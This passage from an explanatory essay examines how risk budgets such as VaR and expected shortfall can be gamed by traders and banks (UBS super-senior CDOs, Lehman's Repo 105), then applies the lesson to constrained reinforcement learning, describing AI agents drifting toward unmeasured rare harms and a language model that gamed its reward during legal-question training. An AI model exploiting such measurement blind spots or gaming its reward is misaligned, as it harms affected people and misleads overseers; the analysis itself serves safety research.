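Even an accurate measure of harm can leave room for great harm. A budget limits one summary of the possible outcomes, such as their average or the loss at the 99th percentile, and very different sets of outcomes can have the same summary. An optimizer can therefore stay within budget while increasing harm that the summary doesn't reflect. VaR, for example, is a single point on the loss distribution, so losses beyond that point can grow without changing it.

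Suppose a position loses $100 million with probability 0.9% and otherwise breaks even. A loss occurs less than 1% of the time, so the 99% VaR is zero. The VaR is still zero if the bank makes the position ten times as large and can lose $1 billion, so a VaR limit does not cap the size of this position.

If the bank instead holds two independent positions of the original size, the chance that at least one of them loses is 1 − 0.991², or about 1.8%, so their combined VaR is $100 million. A single position of twice the size has a VaR of zero, although it is more dangerous. A bank can therefore raise its VaR by spreading its risks. Daníelsson gives a similar example, which he credits to Marco Avellaneda. An investor has $10,000 to put into $100 bonds, each of which pays $2 in interest or, with probability 1%, defaults and becomes worthless. If the investor spreads the money over 100 independent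 bonds, the 95% VaR is $106, the loss from three defaults. If it all goes into one issuer's bonds, the investor gains $200 with probability 99%, so the VaR is below zero. A trader with a VaR limit of $50 would have to choose the single issuer, with its 1% chance of losing everything.

Expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, avoids both problems. For the first position, those cases consist of 0.9 percentage points with a loss of $100 million and 1.6 points with no loss, so the 97.5% expected shortfall is

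(0.9 × $100 million + 1.6 × $0) / 2.5 = $36 million.

Expected shortfall rises from $36 million to $360 million if the position grows tenfold, and for two independent positions it is $72 million, the sum of the two. The Basel Committee later adopted expected shortfall, partly because of properties like these. But expected shortfall is still an average, so a position that loses $9 billion with probability 0.01% also has an expected shortfall of $36 million.

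### Setting VaR with options

A bank can also use options to change the risk of positions it already holds. A put option pays its owner when a price falls below a set level, so it works like insurance. *Optimal Risk Management Using Options* shows which put a bank should buy to minimize its VaR with a fixed amount to spend. Daníelsson describes how a bank could choose the VaR it wants to report and then trade options until it reaches that figure.

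A bank with a 99% VaR of $10 million can lower it to $4 million by buying puts that cover any loss beyond $4 million. To recover some of the expense, it can sell three times as many puts that cover losses beyond a point just above $10 million. Leaving aside the price of the options, a $10 million loss then costs the bank only $4 million, but a $20 million loss costs it $34 million, because it also owes $30 million on the puts it sold. Losses above $4 million now occur on slightly fewer than 1% of days, so the VaR is $4 million. Daníelsson's own sketch pairs buying a put with selling a call, but the bank has to sell several puts to produce the larger extreme losses he describes. He points out that the bank would be within its rights.

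Expected shortfall makes the trade harder to abuse than VaR does, because each additional put the bank sells raises expected shortfall but leaves VaR unchanged. Daníelsson goes too far, though, in adding that expected shortfall would make abuse impossible. If the bank's daily profits follow a normal distribution, the trade lowers its 97.5% expected shortfall from about $10 million to $5.7 million. The bank could sell ten times as many puts as it buys and still report a slightly lower expected shortfall than before the trade, but a $20 million loss would then become a $104 million loss.

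### Larger losses from a VaR limit

A VaR limit can increase extreme losses even if the investor dislikes risk and isn't trying to hide any. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied an investor who maximizes the expected utility of wealth at a future date. The limit allows wealth to fall below a floor only with a small probability. The investor can buy or sell claims on any outcome. Claims that pay out in bad markets are expensive relative to their probability of paying out, because people need money most then.

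A simplified version has three possible markets. The investor starts with $100, has logarithmic utility, and must keep the probability of ending with less than $90 at or below 1%.

| Market | Probability | Price today of $1 in that market | Final wealth without the limit | Final wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 85 cents | $105.90 | $103.80 |
| Poor | 9% | 12 cents | $75.00 | $90.00 |
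| Crash | 1% | 3 cents | $33.30 | $32.70 |

To comply, the investor has to raise wealth in the poor market by $15, which costs $1.80 today. The money comes from the other two markets, so the loss in a crash grows from $66.70 to $67.30. Insuring against the crash instead would cost more per unit of probability, and the limit doesn't require it.

Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern holds in a much more general market. The investor insures against moderately bad outcomes and leaves the worst ones uninsured, up to exactly the probability the limit allows. Before the final date, an investor whose wealth is close to the boundary may also hold more stock than one without a limit, gambling on getting back to the floor. If many investors behave this way, share prices become more volatile in falling markets.

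In their numerical examples, the VaR-limited investor lost only 1% to 10% more in the worst markets than an investor without a limit. But in many cases, losses under the VaR limit were two to ten times those under an alternative limit, which caps the expected size of losses below the floor. This ratio depends on how tight the alternative is, and it was close to one for cautious investors with short horizons. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found that the problem becomes smaller if prices can jump suddenly, because the investor then moves toward insuring against all large losses.

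### Traders who bear little of an extreme loss

Unlike Basak and Shapiro's investor, a trader at a bank may not suffer from every additional dollar of loss. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) consider traders whose satisfaction follows an S-shaped curve. Each additional dollar of profit adds less satisfaction than the one before, and each additional dollar of loss hurts less. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed such a curve to describe how people choose, but Armstrong and Brigo note that following it can also be rational. A trader who has already lost enough to be fired has little more to lose personally, even if the bank does. Shareholders are in a similar position, because limited liability caps their losses at what they invested.

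They prove that neither a VaR limit nor an expected-shortfall limit on such a trader's final portfolio reduces the satisfaction the trader can attain. The proof uses a simple bet with a moderate gain almost all the time and an enormous loss with a tiny probability. Suppose the gain is $1 million and the bank's limit on 97.5% expected shortfall is zero. If the loss has probability s, it can be as large as

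$1 million × (0.025 − s) / s,

because the gains in the rest of the worst 2.5% of cases then offset it exactly. The table gives the result for a trader who gets √x units of satisfaction from a gain of x million dollars and loses 2√x units from a loss of x million.

| Probability of the loss | Size of the loss | 97.5% expected shortfall | Trader's expected dissatisfaction | Expected squared loss, in ($ million)² |
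|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $24 million | 0 | 0.010 | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | $249 million | 0 | 0.003 | 6.2 |
| 0.001% | $2.5 billion | 0 | 0.001 | 62 |

The trader gets about one unit of satisfaction from the gain in every row. As the loss becomes rarer and larger, the trader worries about it less, while the measured risk stays at zero. The same construction works for gains of $10 million or $10 billion, so the trader's satisfaction can get arbitrarily close to its upper bound, or grow indefinitely if it has none.

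The theorem requires two conditions. First, the trader's dissatisfaction must grow slowly enough with the size of the loss, as a square root does. Second, the market must be complete, meaning that the trader can buy or sell a claim on any outcome at a known price, and the price of a claim relative to the outcome's probability must keep rising as outcomes become more extreme. Without the second condition, the trader could not earn enough from taking on the enormous loss to finance the regular gains.

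### ρ-arbitrage

In a later paper, Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, drop the assumption of a complete market. They use the Greek letter ρ for any measure of risk, and define a ρ-arbitrage as a portfolio that

- costs nothing, or less than nothing,
- has a measured risk of zero or less, and
- has some chance of making a profit.

Unlike an ordinary arbitrage, which has no chance of a loss, a ρ-arbitrage may have a chance of a catastrophic loss, as long as its measured risk doesn't exceed zero.

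Under expected shortfall and similar measures, measured risk is proportional to size, so a thousand copies of a ρ-arbitrage also have a risk of zero or less. A trader can add them to any portfolio without raising its price or its measured risk. Armstrong and Brigo prove that if a ρ-arbitrage exists, a trader who counts profits and ignores losses can reach any expected profit, however strict the limit, and that otherwise the limit restricts even this trader. The proof allows for missing products and for a gap between buying and selling prices, but it assumes that traders can deal in unlimited quantities without moving the price.

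Whether a ρ-arbitrage exists thus depends on what the market pays for extreme risk. For 99% VaR, a trader can sell insurance against any event with a probability below 1%, at any premium. For 97.5% expected shortfall, the premium has to be at least 40 times the expected payout. In the first row of the last table, for instance, the trader sells insurance that pays $25 million with probability 0.1%, so the expected payout is $25,000 and the premium has to be at least $1 million. Armstrong and Brigo prove more generally that, in complete markets, a ρ-arbitrage for expected shortfall over the worst fraction p of outcomes exists only if the market values some outcomes at 1/p times their probability or more.

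In the Black-Scholes model, the standard model of option prices, this ratio has no upper limit, so a ρ-arbitrage nearly always exists in theory. But it may depend on an extremely unlikely crash. Suppose an asset has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, meaning its expected yearly return exceeds the interest rate by 0.4 times its volatility. Over a one-year horizon, the trader would have to sell insurance against a fall of more than nine standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in 10²⁰. For every dollar of regular gain, the trader would have to promise to pay more than $10¹⁸ in a crash, far more than all the wealth in the world. Armstrong and Brigo accept that their results about infinite harm fail in real markets, where they expect the harm to be very bad but finite. They also show that a trader restricted to assets with normally distributed returns would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7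 to get around a 99% expected-shortfall limit, which is unrealistic over a year or less.

A test with real option prices gave less reassuring results. Armstrong and Brigo searched for a ρ-arbitrage using the buying and selling prices of S&P 500 options on five days in February 2014. They modeled the index's level when the options expired about five weeks later, first with a GARCH model, which estimates changing volatility from past returns, and then with a mixture of two distributions fitted to the option prices. On all five days and with both models, they found portfolios that cost nothing and had no measured expected shortfall over the worst 0.4% of outcomes, and therefore none over the worst 2.5%. With the mixture model, this held even for the worst 0.01%.

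Taken at face value, that last result means the market valued some outcomes at over 10,000 times the probability the model gave them. An error in the model is a more likely explanation than such a large premium. If the second model had matched every option price exactly, no ρ-arbitrage could have existed, because a portfolio that costs nothing would then have an expected profit of zero at best. The search must have found places where the model and the market differed, much as a trader can find errors in a covariance matrix. A bank that uses such a model for its limits would be exposed whether the difference came from a model error or a real premium. Still, the test covers only one week, and the results for the GARCH model varied considerably between two runs of the same simulation.

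The trader's attitude to losses matters less than the first theorem suggests. In *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020), Herdegen and Khan independently reached a similar conclusion for investors who simply maximize expected return. They show that a risk limit no longer constrains these investors if the available Sharpe ratio is too high. The investors would then take unlimited positions, even with no particular preference for extreme losses.

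### Limits that penalize large losses more than proportionally

Armstrong and Brigo propose replacing the limit on expected shortfall with one based on a risk manager's own utility, in which each additional dollar of loss counts for more than the one before. The simplest example is a cap on the expected squared loss. This quantity, shown in the last column of the earlier table, rises about tenfold each time the loss becomes ten times rarer, so the bets the trader likes most are the first to break the limit. The 2017 paper proves that if a trader's expected satisfaction grows without bound, the risk manager's expected utility must fall without bound, so any floor on the risk manager's expected utility eventually stops the trader. The 2020 paper extends this to markets with a finite number of assets, where such a limit fails only if the market contains an ordinary arbitrage.

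Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, identify the property a risk measure needs: any portfolio that can lose money must have positive measured risk once it is large enough. VaR and expected shortfall lack this property because they grow in proportion to portfolio size, so a portfolio with zero measured risk still has zero at any size. Herdegen and Khan show that a proportional measure can rule out ρ-arbitrage in every market only if it is as strict as measuring risk by the worst possible loss, which would forbid almost all trading. They propose a new measure, Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, which has the property and is no harder to compute than ordinary expected shortfall.

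These proposals would treat large banks more strictly than small ones, since doubling every position would more than double the measured risk. Armstrong and Brigo defend this because large institutions should be able to manage risk better. Estimation is a more serious difficulty, because a squared loss gives the most weight to outcomes that are rarely or never in the data, so a risk manager has to assume how likely they are. If the model gives an extreme loss a probability of zero, squaring that loss doesn't change the measured risk.

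Nobody has shown that a trader could carry out the full strategy. Armstrong writes in *How to make a million*, a plain-language account of this work, that the results are mathematical, that the researchers have not tried the strategies, and that there would probably be practical difficulties. He argues that regulators shouldn't rely only on those difficulties for protection. He also points to collateralized debt obligations, the mortgage-backed products popular before 2008, as an example of how easily derivatives can hide risk in the tail. UBS was among the banks that lost heavily on them.

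### Limits re-applied through time

The theorems about S-shaped utility concern a static limit, which applies once, to the distribution of final wealth. Banks recalculate risk regularly, which can change the result. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, argue that the earlier concerns about VaR came from models that were static or inconsistent over time. In their model, which re-evaluates VaR as trading goes on, those concerns no longer apply. However, their trader is risk-averse, like the one in Basak and Shapiro's model.

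Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, put a trader with S-shaped utility under a continuous limit. At every moment, the risk manager calculates the VaR or expected shortfall over a short window, on the assumption that the trader's holdings stay the same. The trader can hold only one risky asset and cash. In this case, the limit works under a simple condition. If interest rates are close to zero, the asset's Sharpe ratio has to be below

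z / √Δ,

where Δ is the length of the window in years and z is about 2.33 for a 99% VaR. For a window of ten trading days, the threshold is about 11.6, far above the Sharpe ratio of any ordinary asset.

The limit caps the size of the position, which stops a trader without access to options from producing bets like the ones in the earlier table. Such a bet requires the trader to keep adjusting a holding of the underlying asset, and that holding can become enormous as the final date approaches. The condition doesn't involve the level of the limit, but the level still determines how much the trader can hold. In one numerical example, a limit above about 130% of the starting capital left a risk-averse manager worse off than if the trader had done nothing.

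The protection disappears if the trader can buy and sell options directly. A single option can contain the whole bet, and its measured risk may be low on the day the trader sells it. If market moves then push the measured risk toward the limit, the trader replaces the position with a new one that has low measured risk and the same expected satisfaction. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a trader who can buy any option at its Black-Scholes price could do this indefinitely. The trader puts off the loss while its potential size grows, like a gambler who doubles the stake after each loss. Armstrong and colleagues suggest controlling derivatives traders with utility-based limits or stress tests, which calculate losses in specific extreme scenarios.

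### Expected-cost budgets and tail constraints for AI agents

Unlike VaR, expected cost rises when a rare harm becomes larger, so an AI agent under a budget on expected cost cannot increase the harm without limit. But a budget of 1 per run treats a cost of 1 in every run, a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.001 and a cost of 1 million with probability one in a million as equally acceptable. That may be reasonable for harms that people can repair one at a time, but not if a cost of 1,000 means an accident that ends the whole project.

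Training makes the problem worse because the algorithm estimates the expected cost from a sample of runs. Suppose a policy causes a cost of 5,000 with probability 0.001, so its expected cost is 5, which is five times the budget. In a batch of 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that the harm never occurs and the measured cost is zero. The Lagrange multiplier then falls, and training favors whatever earns the most reward. When the harm does occur, the batch's average cost jumps to 50 and the multiplier rises sharply. An accurate average over many batches would reveal the problem, but a developer who tests the finished agent on 1,000 runs still has a 37% chance of never observing the harm.

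Researchers have developed two stricter kinds of constraint for reinforcement learning, and both have a close equivalent in finance. A chance constraint, which is equivalent to a VaR limit, caps the probability that a run's total measured harm exceeds a threshold. For example, it might allow harm above 10 in at most 1% of runs. An agent that causes harm of 1 million in 0.9% of runs and no more than 10 in the rest would satisfy this constraint. Chance constraints therefore make sense only if all violations are about equally bad, as when a robot leaves its permitted area.

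The other kind caps the average cost in the worst fraction of runs, which is expected shortfall. (Reinforcement-learning papers usually call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR.) A cost of 1,000 with probability 0.001 has an average of 100 over the worst 1% of runs, so a budget of 1 on that average would rule it out. A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Armstrong and Brigo also used in their search for option portfolios, makes the constraint practical:

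expected shortfall = the minimum over a of  a + E[max(C − a, 0)] / p.

Here C is the total cost of a run, p is the fraction of runs treated as the worst, and a is a threshold that the algorithm adjusts along with the policy. Costs below the threshold don't count individually, and each unit above it has a weight of 1/p, which is 100 for the worst 1%. The algorithm can then apply a Lagrange multiplier to the result as it would to an ordinary expected cost.

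Such a constraint needs more data, since only a small share of the runs affects it. The worst 1% of 1,000 runs is ten runs, and a harm with a probability of 0.001 may not be among them. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that harm at least once, and about 3 million for a one-in-a-million harm. Simulators can provide that many runs for some tasks, but the runs can reveal the harm only if the designers built it into the simulation. Tests that deliberately create dangerous situations would need fewer runs, and banks run stress tests for the same reason.

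Designers can adapt the proposal to penalize large losses more than proportionally by changing the cost function, without a new algorithm. If they square the total cost of each run, a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.001 has an expected value of 1,000 instead of 1, while a cost of 1 in every run still counts as 1. But squaring makes the estimated cost even more sensitive to whether a rare event occurred in the sample.

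### Which of the theorems' conditions an AI agent meets

An AI agent meets the condition on attitudes to loss more fully than a trader does. Harm counts only toward the budget, so once the agent satisfies the constraint, additional harm in a rare outcome doesn't lower its objective. If a disaster ends the run early, the agent loses the reward it would still have earned, a limited penalty like a trader losing a job. Many tasks also reward accepting a small chance of serious harm. For example, a coding agent that never backs up a database saves a little time on every task but occasionally destroys the data.

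The conditions on the market are much less likely to hold. The theorems assume a trader who can choose almost any distribution of outcomes and scale it up indefinitely at a constant price. A robot with a few motors cannot do that, and in most training environments both the reward and the harm in a single run are bounded. Agents that trade, borrow money or manage large computer systems come closer, because they can repeat the same action thousands of times. The theorems also assume that the trader knows the probability of each outcome. An agent usually has to learn probabilities from experience, so it is more likely to drift toward a rare harm because it never encountered that harm in training than to produce one by design.

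When the bank calculates expected shortfall, the gains in the trader's bet offset the enormous loss. Most AI cost functions prevent such offsetting because they keep reward separate and never go below zero. A measured expected shortfall of zero then means that the agent causes no measured cost in any outcome, and a ρ-arbitrage is impossible. With a positive budget d on the worst fraction p, a harm of probability s can cost at most pd/s. If d is 1 and p is 1%, a harm with probability one in a million can still cost 10,000, but no more. The protection is weaker with a cost model like the one in Safe RLHF, which gives harmless answers negative scores. If fewer than 1% of answers are harmful, the worst 1% also includes harmless answers, and their negative scores can offset the harmful ones.

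Many budgets for AI agents are static in the theorems' sense, because they apply to the total cost of a run. A limit on every step resembles a limit that a bank recalculates continuously. The comparison with options suggests that how well a per-step limit protects depends on how much harm one action can do. A cap on a robot's speed or force restricts the action itself, as a cap on a trader's position does. Keeping the expected cost of each step low offers much less protection if one command can delete a database or send a large payment, because that single action can cause the whole rare loss.

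## Placing harm where or when nothing is measured

A stricter summary of the possible outcomes, such as expected shortfall, helps only if those outcomes include the harm. A risk model may leave out some kinds of loss, and a limit that applies only on certain dates leaves out what happens between them. Harm left out in either way is measured as zero, so an optimizer can add more of it without using up any budget. The Swiss bank UBS built up one of the largest losses of the 2007–2008 financial crisis in this way.

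### Top-rated mortgage securities at UBS

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools debt securities and divides the payments from them into layers. Losses reach the lowest layer first, and the top layer, called super senior, loses money only after all the others are gone. A UBS desk assembled CDOs, mostly from securities backed by American subprime mortgages, and sold the layers to investors. The super senior layers were rated AAA, the highest credit rating, but paid too little interest to sell easily, so the desk kept them.

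UBS held $50 billion of super-senior bonds by the start of the crisis, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report on the losses. The bank's report to shareholders, quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, shows that UBS bought $20.8 billion of these from other firms, so not all of the total was unsold stock.

The profit came from the difference between the interest on the securities and the bank's low cost of borrowing. UBS passed that low cost on to its trading desks without charging more for riskier uses. The difference was small, so the positions had to be large. A margin of 0.2 percentage points, for instance, earns $2 million a year on $1 billion and $100 million on $50 billion.

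For the largest group of super senior positions, the desk bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses, and sometimes a little more. Past price movements suggested that losses would never exceed that, so the desk treated the positions as fully hedged. On a $1 billion position, 3% protection covers the first $30 million. If the historical data contain no fall of more than 3%, VaR based on those data is zero, however many such positions the desk holds. If the securities lose 40% of their value, each position loses $370 million after the hedge pays out.

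The risk reports reflected the desk's view. Key internal reports omitted the positions because UBS considered them "VaR neutral". Other reports showed only net exposure, so they omitted positions with 2% protection as well as those with full protection. Senior managers had no overview of the bank's total subprime holdings. The positions also required little regulatory capital because of their ratings.

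Other controls might have revealed the problem, but some relied on the model's assumptions and others didn't exist. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary of the shareholder report, notes that both VaR and the stress tests relied on data from five years of fairly good markets. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that staff had rejected harsher stress scenarios as unrealistic. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of these positions, and the bank had no hard limits on the size of its balance sheet until mid-2007.

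UBS was careful about some risks, repeatedly refusing requests for higher risk limits and turning down several loans for leveraged deals. At the same time, its board set ambitious profit targets for the investment bank. The combination may have made the super senior positions more attractive, because a desk that has to grow and cannot get a higher limit will look for profits in positions that don't count toward it.

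UBS's write-downs reached about $42.8 billion by mid-2008. Super senior CDOs accounted for $21.7 billion, or 43% of the $50 billion UBS had held in them. The other $21.1 billion came from Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment business, and from the desk that managed the bank's spare cash and had invested in top-rated asset-backed securities. For 2007, the bank reported write-downs of $18.7 billion, half of them on super seniors. Thinly hedged positions made up 63% of the super senior losses that year, or about $5.9 billion. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* puts the cash desk's share of the 2007 total at about 10%.

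### Misjudgment or deliberate use

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers knowingly took incalculable risks to earn bigger bonuses, or that risk controllers saw the danger and ignored it. According to the commission, both groups trusted the ratings, the hedges and the bank's risk systems. Their behavior fits this account. The desk kept adding super seniors in the second quarter of 2007, months after some competitors had started reducing their exposure, and managers considered asking for higher limits to hold more. UBS's own analysts had published warnings about subprime mortgages, but even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer.

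The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about the positions. The regulator relied partly on the bank's internal inquiry, which did not try to establish individual responsibility. Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs* reports that the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared that inquiry, with help from outside law firms. The bank also conceded in its shareholder report that pay had rewarded short-term profits. So the record supports misjudgment as the main explanation, but does not rule out that some traders noticed how little their positions counted and were happy to benefit.

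Whether traders believe a risk measure or exploit it matters more for the remedy than for the size of the loss, because either way they will take as much of an unmeasured risk as they can profitably finance. If the problem was mostly belief, harsher penalties for evasion would have achieved little, and a new model built by the same people might have repeated the error. A cap on face value would have worked in either case, since nobody has to estimate a probability to apply it. The regulator thought a proper approval process for the hedging trades might have produced such a cap.

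### Risks not in VaR

Supervisors call such omissions "risks not in VaR", a term that also covers risks the VaR model treats too crudely. A common cause is using one price series for two different things. Suppose a bank owns $100 million of a company's bonds and has bought insurance against the company's default. If the model uses a single credit spread for both, the calculated risk is close to zero, because a gain on the insurance offsets any loss on the bonds. But the two spreads can diverge. If the bonds' spread rises by one percentage point more than the insurance's, and the bonds lose 5% of their value for each point, the bank loses about $5 million.

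UBS similarly treated an AAA rating on a super senior CDO as equivalent to one on a corporate or government bond. A corporate bond usually loses its rating gradually, but the lower layers of a CDO can be wiped out quickly when many mortgages fail together, leaving the super senior layer exposed.

After the crisis, regulators introduced broad capital charges for risks that VaR models omitted. British regulators also asked banks to identify the risks missing from their own models, estimate the possible losses and hold capital against them. UBS's annual reports from the 2010s include an add-on of this kind. The approach works best for gaps that someone in the bank has already noticed. At UBS, internal auditors had told a risk committee how suddenly CDO layers could erode. The committee asked for an in-depth analysis, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. A requirement to put a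 figure on the risk might have brought it to senior managers sooner, though the figure could still have been far too low if the bank had estimated it from the same five years of prices.

### A penalty on a predicted cost of zero

AI agents can have the same kind of blind spot if they train on predicted costs. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026), teams of agents practice mostly inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results and cost of each action. But the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for costs, is adjusted using costs from real episodes. If the simulator underestimates costs, the team goes over budget in real episodes and the penalty rises.

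Shmueli and Shperberg also construct a case in which this safeguard fails. An agent with a budget of zero chooses once between two actions. One of the actions causes a harm that never appears in the simulator's training data.

| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent scores each action by its reward minus λ times its predicted cost. The unsafe action scores 1 − λ × 0 = 1 and the safe one scores 0, so the agent picks the unsafe one. The real cost is above budget, so λ rises by the same amount after every update, without limit. The agent still picks the unsafe action every time, because λ is multiplied by a predicted cost of 0.

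If the model had predicted a cost of 0.01 for the unsafe action, a hundredth of the true cost, the action's score would have been 1 − 0.01λ, and the agent would have switched away from it once λ passed 100. A rising penalty can therefore make up for a cost that the model underestimates, but not for one that it omits.

The example assumes that the cost model never learns from the violations. In practice, an agent that keeps taking the unsafe action produces new examples of the harm, and training the simulator on them should close the gap, though this may be slow if the harm is rare. If nobody records the harm, the gap cannot close this way and λ does not rise. UBS was in that position until August 2007 because its measured risk did not show a problem.

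Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments show a partial version of the problem. Their simulator underestimated the cost over 14 steps in 17 of 18 training runs. It missed 33% of the actual cost in a task based on the video game StarCraft, and 35% in one with a simulated running robot. In the StarCraft task, the part of the simulator that predicts the cost of a given situation caused an error of less than 1% of the actual cost. The larger error seems to have come from predicting which situations the team would get into. A developer who tests only whether the cost function scores situations correctly would miss this. Comparing average predicted and actual costs could also miss some errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

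Designers can also define the cost in a way that misses some failures. In the StarCraft task, the cost was the number of a team's units lost in battle, which the team could have kept at zero by refusing to fight. The researchers anticipated this and generally counted the surviving units as lost if any enemies were still alive at the end.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case without such a rule. Its researchers trained a language model on legal questions, rewarding surface features of the answers without penalizing failure to commit to one. The reward rose during training, but the share of responses in the required format fell by 79 percentage points on 84 held-out examples, which accounted for the entire loss of accuracy. On the few questions the model still answered properly, it was if anything more accurate than before, so it had probably not lost the ability to answer.

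### Objectives that leave out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), an early theoretical paper, gives conditions under which leaving things people value out of an agent's objective becomes arbitrarily harmful. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, improving one attribute requires giving up some of another. The agent maximizes a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes.

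One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The table shows one possible path, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
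|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide to true utility, because the system improves neglected attributes while barely reducing the others. Later the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls below its starting value. A developer who checked the system only in the first half would conclude that the proxy worked.

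Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Their main theorem says when it is. True utility eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold:

- Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.
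- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds. Each extra dollar of revenue is worth less than the last, while each further loss of well-being matters at least as much as the one before. The theorem also assumes the agent optimizes the proxy as far as possible. Real training often stops earlier, and an omitted attribute that doesn't compete for resources may not decline at all.

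They suggest two remedies. An agent could hold every omitted attribute at its current level, but it would need to know what those attributes are. Alternatively, people could update the proxy regularly so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. UBS's holdings grew for years before anyone added them up, so the second remedy would have required someone to look at what the reports left out.

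Later work extends the argument to language models and agents that use tools. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes blind spots to compression. An evaluator reduces many features of an answer to a single score, so very different answers can get the same one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this alone doesn't prove that gaming will occur, because a score can leave out a great deal and still rank the available options correctly. The danger arises when an optimizer can exploit what the score leaves out.

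Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove that an agent dividing limited effort among several aspects of quality puts too little into those the evaluation doesn't measure, even if it partly shares the designers' goals. Suppose two aspects are equally valuable, only one is measured, and quality in each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation determines half of the agent's motivation and the designers' true goals the other half, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured aspect and 20% into the other. Total quality is then about 5% below the best possible.

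They expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because tools can interact. With T tools, there are T aspects of using each one correctly and up to T(T − 1)/2 aspects of combining them in pairs. The total matches the number of distinct entries in a T × T covariance matrix. If developers can write ten checks per tool, they can cover all 55 aspects for 10 tools, but only about 20% of the 5,050 aspects for 100 tools and 2% for 1,000. These percentages hold only if every aspect needs its own check. A single broad check, such as whether a database is still intact at the end of a task, can cover thousands of combinations, so coverage need not fall this quickly. The growth in combinations still suggests that budgets should depend on outcomes where possible, instead of on a list of forbidden steps.

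### Repo 105 at Lehman Brothers

A bank can also keep a risk out of the figures by holding it only between measurements. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, did this with a transaction called Repo 105. In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank sells securities for cash and promises to buy them back soon after at a slightly higher price. This is effectively a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. In Repo 105, Lehman handed over securities worth 105% of the cash it received, which allowed it to record the transaction as a sale instead (Marketplace, *Lehman execs manipulated data*, 2010).

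According to The Baseline Scenario's *a few words on lehman* (2010), Lehman sold securities shortly before the end of a quarter and bought them back early in the next one. This timing was useful because investors saw only the quarter-end balance sheet.

Suppose a bank has $300 billion in assets and $20 billion in shareholders' equity, a leverage ratio of 15. It raises $50 billion through Repo 105 and uses the cash to repay other debts, which lowers its reported assets to about $250 billion and its leverage to 12.5. A few days later it borrows $50 billion to buy back the securities, which it was exposed to throughout, and its leverage returns to 15.

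According to Financial Training Partners' *lehman brothers whats all the fuss about*, Lehman moved $38.6 billion in this way in the last quarter of 2007. The amount rose to $49.1 billion the next quarter and $50.4 billion in the second quarter of 2008. The last figure was 28 times the $1.8 billion that Lehman's auditors typically regarded as material. Moving that amount lowered the bank's reported net leverage for the quarter from 13.9 to 12.1.

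Financial Training Partners, writing from a credit analyst's point of view, thought the press had overstated the problem. A careful analyst might indeed have doubted Lehman at either ratio. But investors were using the reported ratio to judge whether the bank was reducing its debts, and the transactions grew as the pressure to reduce them increased.

The evidence of intent is stronger at Lehman than at UBS. The bankruptcy examiner's report, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), devotes a whole volume to Repo 105. HousingWire's *Examiner finds ‘Repo 105’ helped disguise Lehman’s ailing health* (2010) quotes an email from the report in which Bart McDade, a senior executive, called the transaction "another drug we r on". A lawyer for Dick Fuld, the former chief executive, said that Fuld had not known about the transactions. In 2011, American accounting standard-setters changed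 the rule behind the 105% figure. This closed the route but did not remove the incentive to look smaller on reporting dates.

### Year-end scores for the largest banks

International rules for the largest banks created a similar incentive. The Basel Committee scores each of these banks on its importance to the financial system, using measures such as its size, derivatives and lending to other financial firms. Most of these measures use year-end values. A score of 130 points brings a capital surcharge of 1% of risk-weighted assets, rising to 1.5% at 230 points and 2% at 330.

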